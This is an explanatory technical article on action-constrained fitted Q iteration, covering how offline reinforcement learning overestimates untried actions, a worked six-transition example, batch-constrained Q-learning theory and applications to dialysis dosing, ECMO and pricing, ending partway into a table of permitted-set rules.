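# Action-constrained fitted Q iteration: learning policies from recorded data using only actions seen in similar states

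## Learning a policy from recorded data with fitted Q iteration

Action-constrained fitted Q iteration is a machine-learning method for learning to make a series of good decisions from records of past decisions by people or machines. The records might hold prescriptions and blood tests, or the movements of a robot. Ordinary fitted Q iteration uses repeated regression to estimate how well each possible action would turn out in each situation, and recommends the action with the highest estimate. The action-constrained form excludes actions that do not appear in the records of similar situations, because estimates for them are little better than guesses. Researchers have not settled on a name for the method, and versions of it include batch-constrained Q-learning, behaviour-supported Q iteration and support-constrained fitted Q iteration.

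The constraint is a repair, so it helps to see first how the unconstrained method works and how it breaks.

### States, actions, rewards and the Q-function

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next. Drug dosing for a chronic illness is an example. Over 90 per cent of people on haemodialysis become anaemic because their kidneys produce too little of the hormone that drives the production of red blood cells. Doctors give a substitute drug, and once a month they measure the patient's haemoglobin and set the next dose. Choosing the dose is difficult because a change takes 70 to 120 days to have its full effect, so a doctor who reacts to every monthly reading can make the level swing above and below the target.

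Escandell-Montero, Chermisi and colleagues (2014), in *Optimization of anemia treatment in hemodialysis patients via reinforcement learning*, put this problem into the form that reinforcement learning requires. It has three ingredients:

- The **state** is a description of the situation at the moment of decision. Theirs contains the current haemoglobin level, its change since last month, the recent doses, and a label for the group of patients who respond in a similar way. The recent doses have to be there because they are still acting. In general the state should carry whatever part of the history bears on what happens next.
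- The **action** is one of five weekly doses, from zero to one microgram per kilogram of body weight.
- The **reward** is a number that scores the result. It peaks when next month's haemoglobin is 11.5 grams per decilitre, the middle of the target range of 11 to 12, and falls away on both sides. For a patient far outside the range the reward instead peaks at a change of 1 gram per decilitre towards it, since abrupt jumps carry risks of their own.

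A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, here a dose to every kind of patient in every condition. Reinforcement learning usually judges a policy by the discounted sum of its rewards over time. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. If γ is 0.9 and three months bring rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the discounted sum is 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. A γ close to 1 gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones, which suits a drug that acts over months.

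The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. If we knew the Q-function of the best possible policy, we could follow that policy by comparing the Q-values of the five doses for the current patient and giving the dose with the highest one. We can therefore approach the problem by estimating Q.

### Learning without trying anything new

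In the batch setting, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, the *batch*, and cannot test an action by taking it, as it could in a simulator or a game. Each transition consists of a state, the action that someone took, the reward that followed and the next state. The rule by which people chose those actions is the *behaviour policy*, and usually nobody has written it down.

How much a learner can get from a batch depends heavily on the rule used to choose the recorded actions. Escandell-Montero and colleagues trained on 5,000 simulated patients over 30 months, drawing every monthly dose at random from the five available. After they discarded some physiologically absurd cases, 138,011 observations remained, with every dose tried in a wide range of states. No hospital would treat patients that way. Doctors follow protocols and their own experience, so real records will hold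 very few cases in which a patient with high haemoglobin received the largest dose. The same researchers note that data from a single strict protocol would strongly bias the learned policy towards that protocol, but that doctors in practice do give different doses to similar patients. A batch learner needs this variation to compare doses. Where a dose was never given to similar patients, no one can check the learner's estimate for it until the policy is in use.

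Work on this problem often calls a policy "safe", which can mean either of two things. The policy may stay within recorded behaviour, taking in each state only actions that someone took in similar states, or it may do at least as well as the behaviour policy, measured by the chosen reward. The first does not guarantee the second. A policy that gave every patient the worst dose on record for their condition would stay within the records and do worse than the doctors. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves that a learner under the constraint will at least match the behaviour policy, but only for problems in which each action has one certain outcome. A policy that is safe in both senses can still cause harm. If doctors had routinely overdosed some group of patients, a policy could stay within their records, match their results,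 and go on overdosing the same group.

### The algorithm

The standard source for fitted Q iteration, or FQI, is Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. Ernst and colleagues had described the procedure in an earlier paper, on "iteratively extending" the time horizon, but the 2005 article gave it the name. It goes like this:

1. Start with an estimate Q̂ that equals zero for every state and action.
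2. For every recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), compute a target: r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′. If the record ends there, with no next state, the target is just r.
3. Fit a regression with the pairs (s, a) as inputs and the targets as outputs. The fitted function is the new Q̂.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new Q̂, and repeat until some stopping rule applies.
5. The final policy is greedy: in each state it takes the action with the highest Q̂.

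Each round uses the same states and actions and changes only the targets. In the first round Q̂ is zero everywhere, so the targets are the rewards, and the regression estimates the reward one step ahead. In the second round each target is a reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated in round one, so the regression estimates the total discounted reward over two steps. After N rounds the estimate covers N steps.

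Regression generalises from recorded states to similar ones, which is necessary because the same state almost never occurs twice when states are continuous, as with haemoglobin levels. It also averages targets over similar patients, so the estimate depends less on chance when outcomes are partly random. The generalisation causes the problem described below, because a regression returns a value for any state and action, even when the data contain nothing similar.

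Ernst and colleagues give a bound that helps to decide how many rounds to run. With rewards of size at most B, stopping after N rounds lowers expected return by at most 2γᴺB/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9 and B = 1, keeping that loss below 0.1 takes 73 rounds. The bound covers only the loss from shortening the horizon. It in effect assumes that each regression has found the true N-step function, so it excludes error from missing data. The other obvious rule is to stop when Q̂ hardly changes between rounds, but with some regression methods Q̂ never settles down.

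When there are few actions, one regression can take the action as an input, or each action can have its own regression, fitted only to the transitions in which someone took that action. With separate regressions, the estimate for a rare dose is based on the few patients who received it, whatever states they were in.

### Trees, kernels and neural networks away from the data

FQI can use any regression method. Good methods make roughly the same predictions where the data are plentiful, but their predictions differ in regions far from the data.

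A regression tree cuts the input space into boxes and predicts, in each box, the average of the targets that fall there. The outermost boxes extend to infinity, so if the highest haemoglobin at which anyone received the largest dose is 10, the tree's prediction for that dose is the same at 13 as at 10. Ensembles average the predictions of many trees. The popular variants differ mainly in where they place the cuts and in whether the targets influence that choice.

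Kernel methods predict a weighted average of the recorded targets, with more weight on nearby examples. The weights add up to one for every query, so when all the examples are far away, the method still averages them without shrinking the prediction toward zero, and the output does not show that they were far away.

Trees and kernels both predict by averaging, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. Ernst and colleagues use this to show that tree-based estimates never exceed B/(1−γ) in size, after any number of rounds. They also prove that Q̂ converges if the averaging weights stay the same from one round to the next, which for trees means freezing the cuts after the first round. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care Units* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) lists decision trees in general among the regressors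 for which FQI converges, but the proof covers only trees with frozen cuts. If the cuts change each round, the estimates stay bounded but may keep fluctuating.

A neural network's estimates have no such ceiling. The common kind of network, with rectified linear units, computes a piecewise linear function, whose outermost piece continues upwards or downwards beyond the last data point. The slope of that piece depends on the fit elsewhere and on the random starting weights. Two networks can therefore agree closely on every recorded transition but give very different values for an unrecorded state and action. When such a value enters the targets and the next fit extends it further, the estimates can grow without limit.

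Q-value estimates can diverge even without a neural network. Ernst and colleagues tried several regressors on a standard test problem in which a program has to drive a simulated car up a hill, using data from 1,000 episodes of random driving. With piecewise-linear functions on a 12 by 12 grid, the estimates diverged to infinity. The same kind of function on a 14 by 14 grid converged on a decent policy, which scored 0.25. An ensemble of trees, which keeps the estimates bounded, scored about 0.30, against 0.36 for the best possible policy. Its estimated Q-function still differed from the true one, and the errors were largest in the regions that random driving had hardly reached.

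The choice of regressor can also change the recommendations considerably on real records. Prasad and colleagues ran FQI on the same intensive-care data with trees and with a neural network, and both versions took about 60 rounds to settle. Each agreed with the hospital about 85 per cent of the time on whether to keep a patient on the ventilator. On which of four sedation levels to give, the tree version agreed in 58 per cent of cases and the network in 28 per cent, barely above chance. Agreement with the hospital doesn't prove that a policy is good, and the researchers suspect that the network overfitted.

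### Why the maximum picks out overestimates

Fujimoto and colleagues named this error *extrapolation error*: an unrealistic value estimate for a state and action that the batch covers barely or not at all. They trace it to three sources. The batch may contain no data for that state and action. It may contain too little to represent a random outcome fairly, as when the only two patients on a high dose both happened to do well. Or the regression may be inaccurate for the transitions the new policy produces, because it weights each error by how often the batch contains that kind of transition, and the new policy may mostly produce transitions that are rare in the batch.

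The estimates come out too high rather than too low because the algorithm takes the maximum over actions. Suppose that in some state all five doses have a true value of 0, and that each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1, with both equally likely. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the five is +1 unless all five are −1, which happens one time in 32. The maximum therefore averages about 0.94 instead of 0, and the algorithm uses this maximum as the value of the state.

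Real errors make this worse because they vary in size between actions. The estimate for an action with hundreds of nearby examples is close to the truth, but the estimate for an action with none can be off by any amount. When a poorly covered action's estimate is far too low, it does no harm because it isn't the maximum. When the estimate is far too high, it often is the maximum. The action with the highest estimate therefore tends to be one with little data in the batch.

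A learner that can act corrects this mistake through experience, and the mistake is sometimes even useful. The inflated estimate leads the program to try the action, the result is worse than predicted, and the new data bring the estimate down. With a fixed batch, the program can't try the action and collect new data, so, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the extrapolation error stays uncorrected throughout training.

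An overestimate at one state also spreads to the states before it. The inflated value enters the target of every transition into that state, and the next regression fits those targets. Each step back multiplies the error by γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 35 per cent of it still remains after ten steps. The maximum may also add new error at each step. If it adds δ at every next state, the error E in the targets settles where E = γ(E + δ), which gives E = γδ/(1−γ). This is 9δ for γ = 0.9 and 99δ for γ = 0.99.

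### A batch of six transitions

A made-up batch, small enough to work through by hand, illustrates all of this. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, the three actions are A, B and C, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.78 | A | 1.0 | end |
| 0.82 | A | 0.6 | end |
| 0.10 | B | 2 | end |
| 0.20 | B | 2 | end |
| 0.52 | C | 1.0 | end |

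Action B is excellent in low states. In state 0.80 it yields −1, but the batch doesn't show this because no one ever took B there. Each action gets its own regression tree. To keep things simple, each tree can have at most one split, at the point that most reduces the squared error.

In round one the targets are the rewards. The tree for A cuts between 0.50 and 0.78 and predicts 0 below the cut and 0.8 above it, the average of 1.0 and 0.6. Both examples of B have the target 2, so its tree doesn't cut and predicts 2 for every state from 0 to 1. The tree for C has one example, so it predicts 1.0 everywhere.

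In round two, five of the six targets stay the same because those transitions end the episode. The sixth transition, A at 0.50, leads to 0.80, where the estimates are 0.8 for A, 2 for B and 1.0 for C. The maximum is 2, so the target for A at 0.50 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Estimate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.50, after round one | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| At 0.80, after round one | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 |
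| At 0.50, after round two | 1.8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| At 0.80, after round two | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 |

Round three produces the same numbers, so the algorithm has converged. Its greedy policy takes B in every state. In state 0.80, B earns −1, while A earned 1.0 and 0.6 in two recorded examples from nearby states.

Suppose someone notices that the batch has no record of B near 0.50 and rules out B there by hand. The policy then chooses A, with an estimated value of 1.8, over C, with 1.0. But A leads to 0.80, where the policy takes B, so the discounted return is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Action C earned 1.0 at 0.52, which is practically the same state as 0.50. The estimate for A at 0.50 is wrong even though the batch contains A at exactly that state, because the target for A included an overestimate of the value at 0.80.

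The usual warning signs are missing. The trees fit their targets almost perfectly, so checking the regression would not reveal a problem. All the estimates are well within the theoretical limit of 2/(1−0.9) = 20 for rewards of at most 2. More data of the same kind would not help, because a thousand more transitions at these six points, with the same outcomes, would leave the tree for B still predicting 2.

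Fujimoto and colleagues derive a general equation for how the error moves, for the case of finitely many states with a separate table entry for each state and action. Write ε(s, a) for the true value of a policy π minus the value computed from the batch, p for the true probabilities of the next state, and p̂ for their frequencies in the batch. For a policy that picks one action per state, the equation reads:

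ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a)] · [r + γ Q̂(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) · ε(s′, π(s′))

Both sums run over next states s′. The first is the local error, which is the difference between the action's true transition probabilities and those in the batch, weighted by the return that follows. The second is the error at the next states, discounted by one step. In the example, if A always leads from 0.50 to 0.80, its local error at 0.50 is zero. The error at 0.80 is −1 − 2 = −3, and 0.9 times that is −2.7, which equals the true value at 0.50, −0.9, minus the estimate, 1.8.

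### The demonstration on fixed batches

Researchers had long known that value estimates can diverge. They were less aware of how badly commonly used algorithms would do on a fixed batch, because those algorithms kept collecting new data as they learned, using a policy close to the one they were learning about. Fujimoto and colleagues trained the algorithms without letting them collect new data.

Their main test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard method of the time for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It uses the same kind of target as FQI. Since nobody can list infinitely many actions to find the best, a second network learns to output the action that the Q-network rates highest, and that action takes the place of the maximum. In each of three set-ups, one DDPG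 agent produced the data and another, with different random starting weights, learned from the data without ever touching the simulator:

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million time steps with a lot of random noise on its actions, and the second learned from the complete record. The noise was there to give the batch wide coverage.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time, for a million steps, on the same growing record. The first agent, which acted with moderate noise, was the only one to add to it.
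- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and produced a million transitions for the second agent to learn from.

The researchers ran each set-up with five random seeds and measured performance every 5,000 steps over ten episodes without noise. They also compared the learner's value estimates with the returns its policy earned when they ran it from recorded states.

The second agent did markedly worse than the agent that collected the data in all three, even with the diverse data of the final buffer. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With expert data, it soon began choosing actions that the expert never took and that its Q-network rated too highly. Its value estimates then rose sharply, and it failed to learn.

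The concurrent result is the most informative, and the researchers themselves call it surprising. Both agents used the same algorithm and had the same data at every moment, yet the gap appeared in every trial. Only the first agent's data came from its own policy. When its Q-network overestimated the value of an action, the agent took that action, and the outcome was soon added to the data. The second agent overestimated actions that the first agent had no reason to try, so no new data corrected those estimates.

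The experiment is limited because it tested DDPG, a relative of FQI whose networks can diverge in ways that bounded trees cannot. It also doesn't separate the three sources of extrapolation error. In the concurrent runs, missing data and a regression that is most accurate in the wrong places could each account for part of the gap. The best evidence that untried actions were at fault is that batch-constrained Q-learning, the remedy in the same paper, kept its estimates stable on the same batches.

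A small counterexample in the appendix shows that the failure can occur without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues use a problem with two states and two actions, where the only reward is 1, for taking the second action in the first state. The batch contains one transition from each state, both from the best policy, which takes the second action in the first state and then the first action to return. A kernel method learns from these transitions. Because it has only one example of each action, its weighted average for that action is the same in both states. With γ = 0.9, the value is about 5.3 for the second action and 4.7 for the first. Each value is correct for the state in which the action was recorded, but the greedy policy takes the second action in both states, including the second, where it earns no reward. The method's updates used only recorded actions, so the targets were correct.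 The error arose at the last step, when the policy compared all the actions.

The standard algorithm, DDPG, can sometimes learn from a fixed batch. The researchers also tested it on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a point with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both from just 5,000 time steps of completely random behaviour. They attribute this to coverage, because random movement in such small problems reaches nearly everything that matters and leaves few actions untried. A hopping robot that moves at random, by contrast, falls over before it reaches most of the states that a good policy would visit.

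## The constrained update, step by step

Constrained FQI restricts the maximum in each target to the next state's *permitted set*, which contains the actions taken in similar states in the recorded data. The finished policy also chooses only from the permitted set of the state it is in. The regression and the rest of the loop stay the same.

### The algorithm

In the version below, two numbers determine which actions a permitted set contains. The *similarity radius* ρ is the largest distance at which a recorded state still counts as similar, and the *count threshold* k is the number of similar examples an action needs to be included. The next section compares other ways to define similarity.

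```
Given: transitions (s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i) for i = 1, ..., n
       discount γ, number of rounds N
       similarity radius ρ, count threshold k

define Permitted(s):
    every action a for which at least k recorded transitions
    have action a and a state within distance ρ of s

# once, before the first round
for each transition i that does not end its episode:
    P_i = Permitted(s'_i)

Q = 0 for every state and action
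repeat N times:
    for each transition i:
        if i ends its episode:  y_i = r_i
        otherwise:              y_i = r_i + γ · max of Q(s'_i, a') over a' in P_i
    Q = regression fitted to inputs (s_i, a_i) and outputs y_i

# to act in a state s
take the action in Permitted(s) with the highest Q(s, a)
```

If a permitted set turns out to be empty, the algorithm needs a fallback, which has a section of its own below.

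Programs usually exclude an action from a maximum by first setting its value to minus infinity. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), which also restricts both the targets and the final choice, sets the value to zero instead. This works under the paper's assumption that no true value is negative. If some are, zero can be the largest value, and the target then uses the excluded action.

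Searching for similar states takes the most computation. A plain search compares each of the n next states with each of the n recorded states, which requires n² distance calculations, or about 19 billion for the 138,011 simulated haemodialysis observations described earlier. An index that organises the recorded states by position can bring the number closer to n log n when a state consists of a few variables, but it saves little when a state has dozens.

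The program has to run this search only once. Permitted sets depend on the recorded states and actions, the radius and the threshold, which all stay fixed while Q changes from round to round. The program can therefore store a yes or no for each next state and action, about 690,000 entries for five doses, and look them up in every round. Repeating the search in each of the 73 rounds would take 73 times as long. Once the policy is in use, each new patient needs one more search, since that patient's state isn't among the stored ones.

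A recent medical application keeps the two parts of the computation separate. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) used the records of 78 patients to learn how to adjust the machines that oxygenate children's blood outside the body. They sorted the states in their training data into clusters and counted how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. The regression used the full patient state instead of the clusters, with a separate set of boosted trees for each action. Coarse clusters are often good enough for counting examples, but using them in the regression would make the value estimates less precise.

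They applied the constraint both when computing the targets and when choosing actions, but unsupported actions kept some probability instead of being excluded. They first fitted the rewards alone and then ran ten more rounds, so their estimates cover eleven hours of rewards, whereas the average trajectory lasted 80 hours.

### The six transitions again

The six-transition batch from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, shows the difference. In one transition, action A leads from state 0.50 to state 0.80 with no reward. The other five end their episodes. A earned 1.0 at 0.78 and 0.6 at 0.82, B earned 2 at both 0.10 and 0.20, and C earned 1.0 at 0.52.

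In this example, the radius is 0.1 and the threshold is one example. Only one transition has a next state, 0.80, so the algorithm needs to store only one permitted set. The recorded states within 0.1 of 0.80 are 0.78 and 0.82. The action was A in both, so the permitted set at 0.80 is {A}.

Round one is the same as before, because all the targets are plain rewards. In round two, the constraint allows only A at 0.80, so the maximum there is A's estimate of 0.8. The target for A at 0.50 is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 1.8 without the constraint.

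| Estimate after round two | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.50, unconstrained | 1.8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| At 0.50, constrained | 0.72 | 2 | 1.0 |
| At 0.80, either way | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 |

The permitted set at 0.50 is {A, C}, since 0.50 and 0.52 are the only recorded states nearby. The policy compares 0.72 with 1.0 and takes C. At 0.80 it takes A.

The estimate for B at 0.80 is still 2, although the true value is −1. The constraint stops the algorithm from using bad estimates, so they no longer spread to earlier states, but it doesn't correct them.

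These numbers assume that each tree keeps its cut from round one. If the cut in the tree for A could change in round two, when the targets are 0.72, 1.0 and 0.6, it would move to between 0.78 and 0.82, because this leaves a squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.08. State 0.80 lies on the new cut. If it falls on the upper side, its estimate drops to 0.6, the next round's target drops to 0.54, the tree returns to its old cut, and the estimates alternate forever. The policy would still take C at 0.50, where the estimate for A never reaches 1.0. But the constraint evidently doesn't make FQI converge when the cuts can move. Freezing the cuts, as Ernst and colleagues do in their convergence proof, makes the estimates converge in this example.

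### Why the restriction has to apply twice

The six transitions show what can go wrong if we train without the constraint and filter the recommendations afterwards, or train with it and then act on the highest estimate. Suppose A at 0.80 really is worth 0.8, the average of its two neighbours, and C at 0.50 is worth the 1.0 it earned at 0.52.

| Restriction | Choice at 0.50 | Estimate | Actual return | Choice at 0.80 | Estimate | Actual return |
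|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice only | A | 1.8 | 0.72 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Targets only | B | 2 | unknown | B | 2 | −1 |
| Both | C | 1.0 | 1.0 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If only the final choice is restricted, the policy takes only actions that have a precedent in the records. It still wrongly chooses A at 0.50, because A's estimated value there includes the reward for taking B at 0.80, which this policy will never do. The estimate is 1.8, but the policy earns 0.72, less than the 1.0 that C would have earned. This mistake is hard to spot because a reviewer who checked each recommendation against the records would find a precedent for all of them.

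Restricting only the targets gives sound estimates for recorded actions, but the estimate of 2 for B is higher, so the policy takes B everywhere. The kernel method failed in the same way in Fujimoto and colleagues' two-state counterexample.

### A radius that is too large

The protection also depends on the radius. As it grows, actions from more distant states join the permitted sets.

| Radius | Permitted at 0.80 | Target for A at 0.50 | Permitted at 0.50 | Choice at 0.50 |
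|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A | 0.72 | A, C | C |
| 0.29 | A, C | 0.90 | A, C | C |
| 0.40 | A, C | 0.90 | A, B, C | B |
| 0.65 | A, B, C | 1.80 | A, B, C | B |

The nearest example of B is at state 0.20, which is 0.60 away from state 0.80. A radius of 0.65 includes that example, so the maximum at 0.80 now includes B's estimate of 2, and the target for A at 0.50 is again 1.8. All the results match the unconstrained run, including the choice of B at 0.80.

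The problems start well before that. At 0.29, the policy already prefers C to A in state 0.80, based on a single example from state 0.52. At 0.40, it takes B in state 0.50, although nobody knows what B earns there.

### What the tabular version converges to

To see what the constraint achieves in principle, it helps to remove the regression. In the tabular version the number of states is finite, each state and action has its own entry in a table, and "similar" means "identical". Fujimoto and colleagues call this version batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQL. It draws one recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) at a time and moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards its target:

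Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ for which the pair (s′, a′) is in the batch. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the update moves the Q-value.

Suppose first that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. We can then draw the batch as a map, with a point for each recorded state and an arrow for each recorded transition, labelled with its reward. For simplicity, we start all entries at zero and update them at once with α = 1. After one round, each entry equals the reward on its arrow. After two rounds, it equals that reward plus γ times the best reward on any arrow leaving the next point. By induction, after N rounds Q(s, a) is the largest discounted sum of rewards along any route of up to N arrows that begins with the arrow for a in s.

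These numbers settle down, because a maximum never magnifies differences. If two tables differ by at most D in every entry, their maxima at any state also differ by at most D, so their targets differ by at most γD. Each round therefore shrinks the distance to the limit by a factor of γ. The limit satisfies

Q*(s, a) = r + γ max Q*(s′, a′), with (s′, a′) in the batch,

and this is the equation for the value of the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs.

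Fujimoto and colleagues prove the result for updates from one transition at a time. They call a policy *batch-constrained* if, in every state it reaches, it takes only actions that the batch contains for that state. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each action in each state has one certain outcome.
- The batch is *coherent*, which means that every recorded next state also appears as the starting state of some recorded transition, unless the episode ends there.
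- The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
- The learner keeps returning to every transition in the batch.

BCQL then converges to the values of the optimal batch-constrained policy. From any recorded state and action, no other batch-constrained policy has a higher value. The last two conditions concern only the updating procedure. Unlike the usual convergence result for Q-learning, the theorem doesn't require the batch to cover the whole problem.

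The proof works because, when outcomes are certain, one observation of an action reveals everything about it. The batch therefore matches the real problem exactly on every recorded state-action pair, and a batch-constrained policy uses only those pairs. Ordinary Q-learning on the same batch never updates the entries for unrecorded actions, so they keep their starting values, but the maximum can still select them. If the table starts at zero and every reward is negative, the maximum will select an unrecorded action in any state that has one.

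Real data can easily violate coherence. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it holds automatically when the data come as trajectories, which is true as long as the trajectories run to their natural end. If a study stops while a patient is still in treatment, the last recorded state has no recorded action. An analyst can mark that point as an end, which makes the batch coherent, but the algorithm then assigns no value to anything that happens afterwards. For children whose neurological scores stayed normal, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues kept only the first 48 hours on the machine, so the value of those patients' last recorded hours leaves out whatever came next.

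The six-transition batch isn't coherent either. No recorded transition starts at exactly 0.80, so the tabular update would have no actions to maximize over there. The similarity radius solved this by using 0.78 and 0.82 in place of 0.80, but the theorem doesn't cover how good such substitutes are.

The theorem for BCQL guarantees that, from any recorded state, the learned policy earns at least as much as any recorded trajectory earned from there on. Fujimoto and colleagues also conclude that BCQL will match or outperform the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the theorem compares the learned policy only with other batch-constrained policies, and a behaviour policy that acts partly at random may not be one of them. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to choose between two treatments, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the batch contains a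 single case, in which the doctor gave the worthless one. The theorem's conditions all hold, but the learned policy gives the worthless treatment every time and earns 0, while the doctor averages 0.5.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

The learned policy can also achieve a higher return than any recorded trajectory. Suppose two patients both start in state S and pass through state M, and let γ = 0.9.

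| Patient | In state S | In state M | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action a, reward 5 | action x, reward 0, end | 5 |
| 2 | action b, reward 0 | action y, reward 10, end | 9 |

After one round, the entries for M are 0 for x and 10 for y. In round two, the update adds 0.9 times the larger entry to the reward for each action in S, because both actions lead to M. The entry for a becomes 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and the entry for b becomes 9. The policy takes a and then y, and earns 14. Each action appears in the data, but no patient received the two in this sequence. A program that copied the better of the two recorded trajectories would earn 9.

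The join is valid only if M includes everything that affects what happens next. If patient 1 reached M with a drug still active that patient 2 never received, and the state doesn't record it, action y may not earn 10 after action a. This is why the state in the haemodialysis problem includes recent doses.

With continuous states, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the algorithm joins them at similar states. The value of 0.72 in the six-transition example comes from such a join, which combines a step from 0.50 to 0.80 with rewards from two other episodes that began at 0.78 and 0.82. Each join can introduce an error if similar states don't have equal values. If every join overstates the value of the next state, the errors add up from step to step, as extrapolation errors do. A smaller radius usually makes each join more accurate but makes joins rarer.

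Some experimental evidence suggests that the constraint lets a learner improve on its data. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 100,000 transitions from an expert program controlling a simulated robot. They made the program act at random 30 per cent of the time and added strong noise to its other actions. Their neural-network version of the method did much better than this noisy demonstrator, while plain imitation and the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms did poorly on the same data. If averaging out the noise were enough, imitation might have recovered the expert's actions, so the successful method must also have told good actions from bad ones by their consequences. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from joining separate trajectories and how much from dropping bad actions one at a time.

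*State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) loosens the requirement for joining trajectories. It assigns values to pairs of states instead of state-action pairs, and lets the policy move from one recorded state to any other that it can reach in one step, even if that step was never recorded. For deterministic problems, the paper proves a theorem parallel to the one for BCQL. More trajectories can then connect, but the learner has to know which recorded states it can reach from each state, and the recorded transitions show this only for steps that were taken.

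### What random outcomes change

When the same action can have several outcomes, observing it once is no longer enough to learn how likely each one is. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the batch gives a policy's exact value, whatever the rewards, only if the outcome frequencies in the batch equal the true probabilities for every state and action the policy uses. An exact match may take infinitely many examples. With a finite batch, BCQL still converges, but to the best policy for a problem in which the recorded frequencies are the true probabilities.

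The maximum then favours recorded actions that happened to turn out well. For example, 20 separate states might each offer a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the batch contains one try of each action in each state, the gamble will have succeeded in about two of the 20 states. In those states, the learner values the gamble at 5 and chooses it from then on, getting an average reward of 0.5 instead of the safe action's 1. A doctor who nearly always chose the safe action would do better there, so the learner is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the recorded behaviour.

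With 30 tries of the gamble in a state, the probability that its average payout exceeds 1 is only about 2.6 per cent, down from 10 per cent with one try, which is a reason to set the count threshold above one. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that BCQL finds the optimal policy, even when outcomes are random, if the learner can sample every action in every state infinitely often. But counting actions doesn't remove every risk from small samples, because the state itself may be rare. Liu and colleagues give examples where BCQL fails for this reason, and they filter by state as well as by action.

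### Between imitation and ordinary FQI

The size of the permitted sets determines how far the policy can depart from the recorded behaviour. If each set contains only the action that the person in the record took next, the target becomes r + γQ(s′, a′) for that action a′. The update then no longer involves taking a maximum, which would favour overestimates. Q estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, and the policy repeats the recorded actions. If every set contains every action, the algorithm is ordinary FQI.

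Between these extremes, enlarging the sets raises the targets in a given round or leaves them unchanged, because adding actions can't reduce the maximum. If the regression is an average with fixed weights, the same holds for the estimates in all later rounds. But the true return doesn't necessarily rise. In the six-transition example, the estimate for A at 0.50 rose from 0.72 to 1.8 as the radius grew, while the policy got worse.

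A small set of allowed actions can leave out the best one. If nobody ever took that action in similar states, the algorithm can't recommend it, no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected. According to *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), methods that keep strictly to the recorded samples have this weakness, and it matters most when there are very many possible actions or the recorded behaviour was poor or monotonous.

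*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tests several algorithms on a simulated pricing problem, including plain FQI, simple imitation and the constrained method, which lies between the two. Each algorithm learned from 500 recorded episodes how to sell 30 units of perishable stock over 20 periods at one of ten prices. The recorded seller had a sensible favourite price for each of four levels of demand and mostly stayed near it. The constrained method permitted a price if its estimated probability in that state was at least a set fraction of the most common price's, and it applied this rule to both the targets and the final choice. Its policy earned 92.0 per cent of the best possible return, compared with 24.7 per cent for plain FQI and 96.8 per cent for imitation.

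The gap between 92.0 and 24.7 shows how much the constraint can help, although some of the gap may come from Rawat's deliberate choice to run FQI without a common stabilising technique. The imitation result shows that when the recorded behaviour is already close to the best, choosing among permitted actions can gain little and may do worse than imitation, because the Q-function sometimes rates a slightly worse price above the usual one.

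Rawat then made the recorded seller choose prices almost uniformly at random. The constrained method fell to 25.6 per cent, about the level of plain FQI. Because all ten prices were nearly equally likely, the constraint allowed every price in every state. But the batch didn't contain enough examples of each price in each state. The problem has 2,480 combinations of stock, demand and time, and so 24,800 combinations of state and price, while 500 episodes of 20 periods supply only 10,000 transitions. The constraint depended on how likely the seller was to choose a price, not on how many times the seller had tried it in a similar state.

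## Deciding which actions were seen in similar states

Rawat's rule is one of four ways to build a permitted set when there are only a few distinct actions. The table gives the condition under which each one permits action a in state s. The fourth, the probability threshold, has two versions.

| Rule | Permits a in s if | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
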